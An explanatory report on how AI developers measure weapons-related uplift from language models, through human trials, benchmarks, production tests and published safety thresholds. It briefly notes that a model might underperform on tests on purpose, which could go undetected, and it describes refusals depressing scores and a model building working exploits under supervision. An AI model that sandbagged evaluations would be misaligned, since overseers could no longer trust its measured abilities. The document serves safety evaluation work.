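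Critics of these trials argue that experts will benefit from each new model before novices do, so a trial that detects novice uplift gives a late warning. They also point out that past attackers often had scientific training, including members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, some of whom had graduate degrees. But the cult's biological program failed, which is also evidence against the critics. According to Eden and colleagues, the cult lost tacit knowledge when it moved its operations to a new site.

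The main argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. The expected number of successful attacks from a group is

number of people × share who would try × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose a country has 300 million people without advanced training in biology and 200,000 with it, and the same share of each group would try to cause harm. The untrained group is 1,500 times as large, so the two groups would be equally dangerous if a trained person were 1,500 times as likely to succeed. If untrained people have almost no chance of success, a model could multiply that chance many times and experts may still be the greater danger. But if a model raises it to even a small fraction of the experts' chance, untrained people can become the greater danger because there are so many more of them.

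Nobody has measured these chances for real attacks, so the calculation can't settle the dispute. It does show that measuring uplift in only one group could miss most of the risk.

Expert uplift is harder to measure because experts differ so much in experience and skill that a small trial could easily put more of the better ones in one group. Researchers could instead have each expert do two similar harmless tasks, one with a model and one without, and compare that expert's two results. Half of the experts would start with the model and half without it, so that practice on the first task didn't systematically favor either condition. But anything an expert learned from the model during the first task would carry over to the second.

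## What a high or a low score allows one to conclude

Trials with people take months, and separate trials for novices and experts would take even longer, so developers have to estimate uplift for most new models from tests that the model takes alone. The usual argument is that a model that can't recognize correct answers is unlikely to help anyone, while one that can may still be little help in practice. Ho and Berg reason this way about biology benchmarks. Whether the argument works depends on how often models that give uplift get low scores and how often models that give none get high scores.

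### One hundred invented models

Suppose 20 of 100 models give people real uplift. A recognition test that flags every model scoring above a certain mark catches 19 of the 20, but it also flags 56 of the other 80, because many models can recognize correct information about the subject without being much practical use. A production test, which is harder to do well on, flags 12 of the 20 and only 4 of the 80.

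| | Recognition test | Production test |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, gives uplift | 19 | 12 |
| Flagged, gives no uplift | 56 | 4 |
| Chance that a flagged model gives uplift | 19 of 75 (25%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Chance that an unflagged model gives uplift | 1 of 25 (4%) | 8 of 84 (10%) |

Before any testing, a model picked at random has a 20% chance of giving uplift. A high recognition score raises that chance only to 25%, but a low one cuts it to 4%. A high production score raises it from 20% to 75%, while a low one lowers it only to 10%. In this example, recognition is the better test for ruling uplift out and production for ruling it in.

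The same calculation works for any starting point if we use odds:

odds after the test = odds before × (share of models with uplift that get this result / share of models without uplift that get it)

A high recognition score multiplies the odds of uplift by 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.4, and a high production score multiplies them by 0.60 / 0.05, or 12. A low recognition score divides the odds by 6, but it is less reassuring when more models give uplift. If 60 of the 100 models gave uplift instead of 20, a low recognition score would leave a 20% chance of uplift instead of 4%.

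A developer could also run the cheap recognition test first and give the production test only to the 75 models it flags. If the two tests' errors are independent, the production test would flag about 14 of these models, and about 80% of those would give uplift. The other 61 would have scored high on recognition and low on production, and about one in eight of them would give uplift. A trial with people would be most useful for these unclear cases.

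Trials measure uplift directly, but a small trial can be worse than a recognition quiz at ruling it out. If people without models succeeded at the rate Hong and colleagues saw, a trial the size of theirs would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time. Suppose each of the 100 models went through such a trial, with a 5% false-positive rate. A model with no significant result would still have a 14% chance of giving uplift if real uplift means doubled odds, or a 7% chance if it means tripled odds. Both are higher than the 4% chance that remains after a low recognition score.

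A trial gives more than a yes-or-no answer because its estimate comes with an upper limit. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, partly because better tools could make the same models more useful.

### When a low score is misleading

The 4% figure holds only if the recognition test misses just one of the 20 models that give uplift. Several things could hide a model's ability from the test. If they hid the ability of four more models, the test would miss five, and 5 of the 29 unflagged models, or 17%, would give uplift. That is barely below the 20% that the developer started with.

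Refusals are the easiest cause of a low score to correct for. OpenAI uses probes to find them and also reports each score with refusals counted as right. If a score is still low with that correction, refusals can't be the reason. For example, GPT-6 Astra scores below the expert mark on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA whether or not refusals are counted as right.

Researchers differ in how cautiously they handle refusals. When Zhang and colleagues ran four models on the Long-Form Virology tasks without human help, they scored refusals as zero, so the results may understate what the models could do. Liu and colleagues excluded refusals and marked a score as low-confidence if the model had refused at least half of the time. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score for DNA design is marked low-confidence for this reason.

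Testing a helpful-only model avoids most of the problem. Anthropic took several of its September biology scores from a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 because refusals had lowered the ordinary version's scores. But the helpful-only version came from an earlier stage of training, and it still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic believes this didn't significantly affect its conclusions.

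*Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should test models both before and after adding safety measures, and criticizes most of them for reporting only one set of results. The earlier tests show what a model could do if the safety measures failed, and the later ones show whether the measures work.

Weak elicitation is harder to detect, because one can't tell from a low score how much better the model could have done. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of developers' reports from around the release of Claude Opus 4, argues that tests often underestimate models because of poor elicitation. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, since different prompts, further training, longer runs or better supporting software might improve them. A lower bound can show that a model has an ability but isn't enough to show that it lacks one.

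Even routine changes to a test can move scores. Anthropic recently updated how it runs the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55%, and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, but changes of this size could matter for a model that scored three points below the threshold for concern, though not for one that scored 40 points below it. To rule out an ability, a developer therefore needs a score well below that threshold as well as a serious attempt at elicitation.

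A model might also do badly on purpose, and OpenAI says it probably could not reliably detect this if the model tried to hide it.

Another objection is that a model can look up what it doesn't remember. Some recognition tests measure only what a model remembers, but many people use models that can search the web and run programs. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend testing models with tools, and they provided web search for the robot task. A recognition test without tools could underestimate a model that remembers little but is good at research.

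Recognition tests could allow tools too. Searching also has limits, since even expert virologists with internet access did poorly on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). A low score on a test like the VCT is more reassuring than a low score on textbook facts that anyone could look up.

The last objection is that a model may be able to produce an answer it doesn't recognize. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of how well models understand long audio recordings, allows a direct check because it had five closed-source models answer the same harmless questions in both formats. In 39% of cases the written answer was only partly right. The table shows the rest, as percentages of all cases.

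| | Written answer right | Written answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct option | 21% | 19% |
| Chose a wrong option | 6% | 15% |

Among the cases in the table, models that chose a wrong option still wrote a right answer 29% of the time (6 of 21), compared with 53% for models that chose the correct option (21 of 40). A wrong choice therefore made a right written answer less likely but far from ruled it out. On one question about summarizing a recording, all five models wrote the right answer, but four picked a more dramatic wrong one when they saw the options.

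These figures concern single questions. A low average over hundreds of questions is much stronger evidence, because the options are unlikely to mislead a model every time. Averaging doesn't correct for refusals or weak elicitation, which can lower the score on every question. The premise that low scores are safe is therefore reasonable when a helpful-only model had suitable tools and the tester tried hard to get good answers, but it is much weaker for a quick test of the version the public will use.

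### Why scores on different tests rise together

Recognition and production are only weakly linked on single questions. In *LongAudioSpan*, when a question that models got right in multiple choice was compared with one they got wrong, the first had the better written answer 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no link. If recognition and production scores correlated strongly across many models, however, developers might hope to use the cheaper recognition test to assess both.

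Multiple-choice and open-ended scores can agree much better when they are for whole models. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes turning open-ended questions about images into multiple-choice ones. On three sets of questions, the multiple-choice scores correlated at 0.85, 0.71 and 0.97 with an AI grader's scores for the open-ended answers. When the researchers graded the open-ended answers by fixed rules instead, those scores correlated with the AI grader's at only 0.09, 0.19 and 0.00. The grading method made more difference than the presence of answer options.

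Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in different subjects. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as math or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes most of this correlation to one large component, general capability. A second, much smaller component seems to describe models that are good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps at math.

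Scores on two tests can correlate just because both rise with general capability. Schoolchildren with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older, but shoe size is a poor guide to reading among ten-year-olds.

Suppose a recognition score and an uplift score each correlate at 0.9 with general capability and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other will be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. General capability then accounts for 81% of the variation in each score, and other causes account for 19%. If a developer looks only at recent models, whose general capability is spread over a third of the original range, the contribution of general capability shrinks to a ninth, from 81 parts to 9, while the other causes still contribute 19. The correlation between the two scores falls to 9 / (9 + 19), or 0.32.

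Epoch AI warns that comparing models from different years raises correlations for this reason. One benchmark it uses covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. A developer deciding about a new model usually wants to compare it with other recent models, and saturation makes that harder because it pushes their scores close together.

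A correlation also does not measure the size of an effect. If five successive models raised novices' success rate by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 percentage points, uplift could correlate perfectly with test scores and still be negligible.

Uplift also depends on how people use a model. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) compares benchmark scores with people's ratings of models. The two agreed closely in most areas, but ratings for language assistance and open question answering, two of the areas most like asking a model for help, had no correlation with most benchmarks. However, each correlation comes from only four average scores. With so few, two unrelated measures will have a correlation of 0.8 or more about one time in ten, so both the agreement and the exceptions are uncertain. People may also rate a model highly without having achieved more by using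 it.

In Zhang and colleagues' on-screen study, a model's score poorly predicted how well novices did with its help. The best model working alone did far better in molecular biology than on Humanity's Last Exam, but novices with models did about equally well on both. About 83% of participants with models tried to check the models' answers. Yet those who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which suggests that many novices couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. Even when they were completely confident, their average score was only about 45%.

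Researchers would need separate trials of many models to measure how well any test predicts uplift. The laboratory trial with 153 novices didn't measure the uplift from any single model, because participants could switch freely between models from three companies, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available partway through. The Los Alamos pilot tested a single model, but only five people used it. Nobody can yet replace the invented numbers for the 100 models with real ones.

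### What forecasters expected from the laboratory trial

Without such data, a developer could ask experts to estimate how much a model's abilities would help people in practice. The Forecasting Research Institute checked how accurate such estimates are by asking 77 people to predict the results of the trial with 153 novices. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes this survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The table shows median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

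| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall forecast of 12% for the internet-only group may have been about right. Five of the group's 76 members succeeded, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of about 2% to 15%. For the group with models, the range is about 1% to 13%, so the forecast of 27% was clearly too high. Even the superforecasters predicted too high a rate.

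Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, mainly because they overestimated how well novices would do with or without a model. They expected models to multiply the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters expected it to double. Experts may forget how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups of forecasters were small, though, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

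The respondents also estimated the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

Three months later, 65 of the respondents learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the 15 people who had forecast the trial's results most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. A small change seems reasonable, because the trial was small and covered only novices, and an outbreak could also result from an accident in a professional laboratory.

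Parry and colleagues then asked the respondents to suppose that a repeat of the trial with newer models found a fivefold uplift, with 25% of novices succeeding with models and 5% without. The median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. The respondents thus saw novice uplift as a warning sign, but they didn't expect the risk of an outbreak to rise in proportion to it.

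An earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about a similar risk. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if models gained several new abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That increase is larger than the one respondents to the later survey predicted for a fivefold uplift in the laboratory. The comparison doesn't show that experts give test scores too much weight, because the surveys had different respondents and the earlier one combined several abilities. There is some reason to suspect that they do, though, since most respondents to the later survey expected models to be more useful in the laboratory than they were.

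After seeing the results, the respondents expected 7% of novices with models to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues point out that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. If practical help from models also improves faster than expected, these forecasts will be too low.

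## How published safety thresholds use these tests

Developers have published thresholds that determine which safeguards a model gets, and they have to decide which thresholds each new model meets before researchers know how well each test predicts uplift. Most of these thresholds describe help that a model gives to people or work that it does by itself, but much of the routine evidence, especially in biology, still comes from multiple-choice questions.

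### What the thresholds describe

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviews the safety policies of 12 companies, including xAI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of five companies' policies. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The table combines the wording quoted in the two papers with the companies' own reports.

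| Company and level | What crosses the line | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon | Uplift |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Standing in for the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon | Uplift to a skilled team |
| OpenAI, High | Giving novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | Uplift |
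| OpenAI, Critical | Helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or doing all the engineering without people | Uplift or production |
| Amazon | Giving non-experts expert-level instruction and material uplift, so that they can reliably make and use a weapon | Uplift |
| Google DeepMind | Giving uplift over a baseline to actors with no more than medium resources | Uplift |
| Meta | Giving uplift over textbooks, the internet and existing AI | Uplift |
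| xAI | An attack that kills more than 100 people or does over $1 billion in damage | Harm |

No threshold in the table describes recognition. xAI's threshold is the furthest from what a test can measure, because a developer would also need a theory of how a model's abilities lead to deaths or damage. xAI offers part of that theory. Stelling and colleagues say it has published the most detailed account of the steps by which someone could misuse AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon.

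Cybersecurity thresholds more often describe production. In the version that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, Meta's policy describes a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. It also names an ability that would make this possible, reliably solving complex capture-the-flag challenges at a professional level. These challenges require the solver to break into a test system and retrieve hidden text, so the threshold corresponds to an existing kind of test.

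OpenAI ties its High threshold in biology to an "indicative threshold" score on each of four tests, two of which it labels multiple-choice and two open-ended. None of these tests measures uplift. Anthropic instead publishes scores it would consider "notable" and weighs them together with other evidence.

Anthropic and OpenAI use different thresholds on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Anthropic's is the average expert score of 22.1%, while OpenAI's is 31%, a score that about one expert in five exceeds. The difference no longer matters for the companies' best models, which score above 50%, but developers can no longer use either threshold to tell whether a new model is more dangerous than the last.

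### From Claude Opus 4 to CB-1

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its policy had one main weapons threshold, which covered significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic applied it to all four CBRN categories, whereas CB-1 covers only chemical and biological weapons.

Gupta and colleagues list a trial with eight to ten people in each group, in which access to Opus 4 raised scores 2.53-fold. That is about half the fivefold increase that Ho and Berg describe as the threshold for concern in an Anthropic trial. Anthropic still added extra protections because it could not rule out that the model had the dangerous ability, though it could have released the model without them if it had required proof of danger.

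Under that rule, once models outscore experts on the routine tests, those tests won't show any new model to be safe, and more tests of the same kind can't change the decision.

Anthropic's policy has since moved away from a single yes-or-no question. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company still commits to a minimum set of protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. These include access controls, security measures and classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges). The new policy also recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, but Anthropic does not unconditionally commit to making that argument itself. In May, Anthropic revised the threshold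 for novel weapons to better match the danger it had in mind.

Anthropic now says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. In its September decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, the company writes that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, but it treats this model as having passed, as it did with earlier, weaker models.

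The decision about Mythos 5.1 did not have to rest on its test results. The model scored 58% on the VCT, far above the mark for a notable result. On two long-form virology tasks, where the mark is 0.80, it scored 0.81 and 0.87. The 0.81 is so close to the mark that it would be a weak basis for a decision on its own. On a DNA design test, the model met all the criteria for only one of ten targets, although even the lower level of concern requires all ten. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether a design would work.

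This approach avoids long arguments about small differences in scores. But a developer who stops checking how far a model is above the threshold may not notice when the protections designed for that threshold are no longer enough. Partly for that reason, Anthropic has a second threshold for models that could replace rare experts. These models would need more than the CB-1 protections.

### Why Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2

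A model crosses the CB-2 threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to develop and deploy a novel weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists. Anthropic's automated evidence comes from two tests it runs with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. Both use unpublished data, so a model can't have memorized the answers.

In the first, the model receives RNA sequences with a score for each, but no explanation of what the scores measure. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Since 2018, Dyno has given this challenge to 57 people with strong backgrounds in biology and machine learning. Anthropic considers it notable if a model's average score is above the 75th percentile of these people, and more notable if it is above the best person's score. Mythos 5.1 passed the 75th percentile on both prediction and design. On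 prediction, it also passed the 90th percentile, and one of its eight attempts beat the best person's score.

In the second test, the model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble correctly. The threshold for a notable result is the score of a standard protein model used in a simple way. Mythos 5.1 beat that score using only its own knowledge and reasoning.

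Mythos 5.1 therefore passed a notable mark on both tests, and Anthropic still decided that it had not reached CB-2. The company describes such tests as early indicators of abilities that are necessary for the threshold but not sufficient. Its decision rested mainly on what people found when they worked with the model, and it named four weaknesses:

- The model rarely had new ideas and tended to settle on the same design however users prompted it.
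- It built on a user's approach instead of questioning it, and overlooked how errors add up over a long project.
- It almost never invented a citation, but sometimes misreported what a real paper had found.
- It gave estimates without expressing uncertainty, and made plans that ignored limits such as laboratory space and staff.

None of these would necessarily lower a score on the RNA test, which gives the model a clear goal and a fixed set of data. A world-leading specialist also has to decide which goals are worth pursuing and notice when a project is going wrong. Anthropic has no automated test for that kind of judgment, so it relies on experts' opinions.

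Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but criticized how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. The decision may have depended on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Anthropic had not published an independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had published one for the risks of automated AI research. The reviewers also suspected that the RNA test did not elicit the model's full ability, and estimated that people in that test had received two to ten times the model's resources.

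The small number of experts is the most serious of these problems. Only three people gave ratings and one of them found the model nearly useless, so a different three could easily have left another impression. Weak elicitation on the RNA test matters less, because Anthropic wasn't relying on a low score there. It would matter more if the experts had also failed to get the model's best work, which Anthropic says is difficult even for experienced researchers.

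Despite the negative decision, Anthropic restricts access to dual-use biology research more tightly on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 than on weaker models such as Opus 5. In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that tests of this kind would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

### OpenAI's ratings in biology and cybersecurity

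OpenAI rated both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra as High in biology and chemistry. Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of the four tests when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, though OpenAI thinks two of those three may be saturated. It describes the High rating as a precaution and says laboratory studies of uplift may eventually change it. Results on recognition and short written answers were therefore enough for OpenAI to put safeguards in place, but it does not present them as proof that a novice would succeed.

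For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI has replaced most of its earlier tests. In the four it now uses, models predict unpublished laboratory results about proteins and viruses. Astra scored below all four provisional thresholds. It came closest on a gene-therapy test that Dyno developed, scoring 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI based the thresholds partly on internal discussion and, for three of the tests, on a survey of 14 outside experts. It expects to change them as it learns more.

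Whether a model looks worrying or reassuring can depend on whether the developer compares it with an existing tool or with an expert's idea of what would be dangerous. On OpenAI's version of the gene-therapy test, a simple use of the standard protein model scores 0.29. Astra scored far above that but still fell short of OpenAI's threshold. If OpenAI had required only that a model beat the standard tool, as Anthropic does, Astra would have met the threshold. The two companies' versions of the test give models different data and use different scoring, so the results can't show which company's model is better.

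OpenAI's cybersecurity decisions relied much more on working artifacts. A model reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened [well-protected] real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them. It also does so if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In July, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 as High because its two larger versions could find flaws and write parts of exploits, but could not complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves.

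On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, given early results, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold.

Some of the evidence came from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws had been in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different one and used that. So OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

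OpenAI's own experts then gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack in a laboratory. They supervised the model for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Attacking the operating system took less than 12 hours.

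Results from Irregular, an outside security company, were less clear. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's published account of its own expert tests covers one browser and one operating system, which may not count as "many" systems. The rating is still sensible, because successes on two such different targets suggest Astra would succeed on others, and waiting for a long list would be reckless.

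The cybersecurity evidence let OpenAI move from "cannot rule out" to "meets the threshold" in 25 days. In biology, OpenAI has kept its models at High as a precaution without reaching a similarly firm conclusion. A developer can test an exploit on its own computers, but nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon.

### What counts as material uplift

Most of the biology thresholds use words such as "significantly," "meaningful" and "material." Stelling and colleagues criticize companies for leaving "meaningful uplift" undefined. They scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight companies scored 10% or less on having numerical thresholds for risk. None defined the risk it would accept as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity.

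Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practices found in the industry would score 54%, so some of the gaps would be easy to close. The scores measure what companies had put in writing by 2025, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

Amazon's assessment of Nova Premier, also from 2025, shows why the missing definition matters. Its threshold requires "material uplift" beyond public tools. Krishna and colleagues report that an outside auditor, Nemesys Insights, had experts rate the model's answers to 120 questions. The 78 direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. The auditor concluded that the model had a necessary but not sufficient ability for crossing the threshold. Nobody answered the same questions using only public tools, so the exercise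 could not have measured uplift under any definition.

In the same assessment, Nova Premier scored higher than its predecessor on question-and-answer tests of security knowledge, which measure recognition, but did no better on 40 capture-the-flag challenges, which measure production. Amazon took this as evidence that the model was safe to release. However, content filters stopped at least one attempt, so the result reflects the safeguards as well as the model's ability.

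In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues from Amazon and Nemesys proposed counting uplift as material only if it passes two tests. The difference must be statistically significant at the 5% level after correcting for multiple comparisons, and it must be at least 10% of the measure's range, or ten percentage points on a scale from 0% to 100%.

They applied the definition in a study with 527 people who had limited training in the relevant science. One group wrote plans with only the internet, a second wrote them with a pre-release model, and a third wrote them without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. Experts rated the plans without knowing which had involved the model. An improvement counted as material only if it appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones.

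The study credited the model with expert-level instruction in a domain if at least 10% of the rated plans reached that level. The model met this standard in all four domains, with shares ranging from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon then added safeguards in that domain, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when the researchers tested it again. A developer that relied on the quality of the model's instructions would have flagged all four domains, and a policy that covered only chemical and biological weapons would have missed the radiological uplift.

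Setting the numbers in advance is an improvement because a developer can't decide after seeing the results that a gain was too small to be "material." But a fixed number of percentage points works badly for rare events, since a ninefold increase from 1% to 9% would not count.

The study itself had this problem. Technical experts gave the biological plans made with the model an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon. Even if the plans made without it had no chance, the gain would have been seven percentage points, which is too small to count. The biological plans could still have shown a large enough gain on other measures, such as accuracy, so the finding of no material uplift isn't meaningless. But a rule for rare catastrophes should probably include a ratio as well as a difference.

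Some of the improvement in the revised plans may also have come from extra time. The people revising their plans had four more hours as well as access to the model, and no group spent the second day revising without it. Requiring uplift in new plans too makes a false alarm less likely, but a model that is excellent at improving existing plans and no help in starting one would never meet the threshold.

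Experts rated the written plans, as in the earlier planning trials. Researchers could also apply the definition in a laboratory, but they would need much larger groups than those in the trial with 153 novices.

### A role for each kind of test

Developers could run benchmarks on every model as an early warning. A high score would lead to production tests, and success on those would trigger stronger safeguards. Developers would run trials with people less often, to check whether the other two tests still predict practical help. OpenAI's cybersecurity rating already resembles the first two steps.

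METR proposes running trials about twice a year, and more often over time, while companies continue to test each model with benchmarks. In biology, METR estimates that the trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, compared with $0.4 million to create the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Benchmarks can be reused, but this is worth less if models beat the experts within months and the benchmark can no longer rule anything out. One trial could cover several models, and because most of its costs are fixed, adding another model is fairly cheap once the participants are in place.

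METR considers a shortage of skilled staff the main obstacle to running these trials. Four people worked on the novice trial for over a year, including time to design the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants. METR suggests that companies pool their money to pay for permanent teams, or that government institutes run the trials.

Reliable trials may cost more than the published figures suggest. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, as in the novice trial, a study would need roughly 300 to 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The novice trial had about 75 in each. A series of small trials could repeatedly find no significant effect while uplift doubled. Combining their results would help, but only if the tasks stayed the same and the models didn't change too much between trials.

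Delay is harder to avoid, because a developer that released a model just after one trial began would have to wait about six months for the next, and then another eight weeks for participants to finish. By then, the developer would probably have replaced the model. The results would still help to interpret benchmark scores, but they would come too late for the developer to use in deciding how to release the model.

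METR argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. It distinguishes between when a company should start developing a safeguard and when that safeguard has to work reliably. Classifiers for dangerous biology requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Using them early also gives a company time to fix mistakes, such as blocking harmless scientific questions. Otherwise, a company may have to delay a model, as OpenAI did with Astra. OpenAI already had cybersecurity safeguards, but it delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened them.

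Early safeguards have drawbacks even when they work as intended. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks that have little to do with security. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. If a benchmark that every new model passes is enough to trigger such restrictions, they will hinder researchers and defenders even if the model adds no danger. Production tests could reduce these false alarms, but a developer that waited for a working result before building any safeguards would be unprepared if the result came suddenly.

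METR's plan also depends on a company being able to correct a mistake. If a trial shows more uplift than expected, the developer of a closed model can tighten its safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. A developer that has published a model's weights can't take back the copies people have downloaded. METR accepts that its plan doesn't work for such releases, or when the possible harm between two trials is too great.

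If a developer can't recall a model once it is released, the trial would have to come first, or the cheaper tests would have to leave a wide margin of safety. Developers sometimes argue instead that a new open model adds little to what people can already get from existing ones. Reflection AI's planning trial compared Beam with Kimi K3 in this way. The comparison is relevant to a single release, but Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. Each model might add only a little to the one before it, while the help available to everyone grew a great deal.
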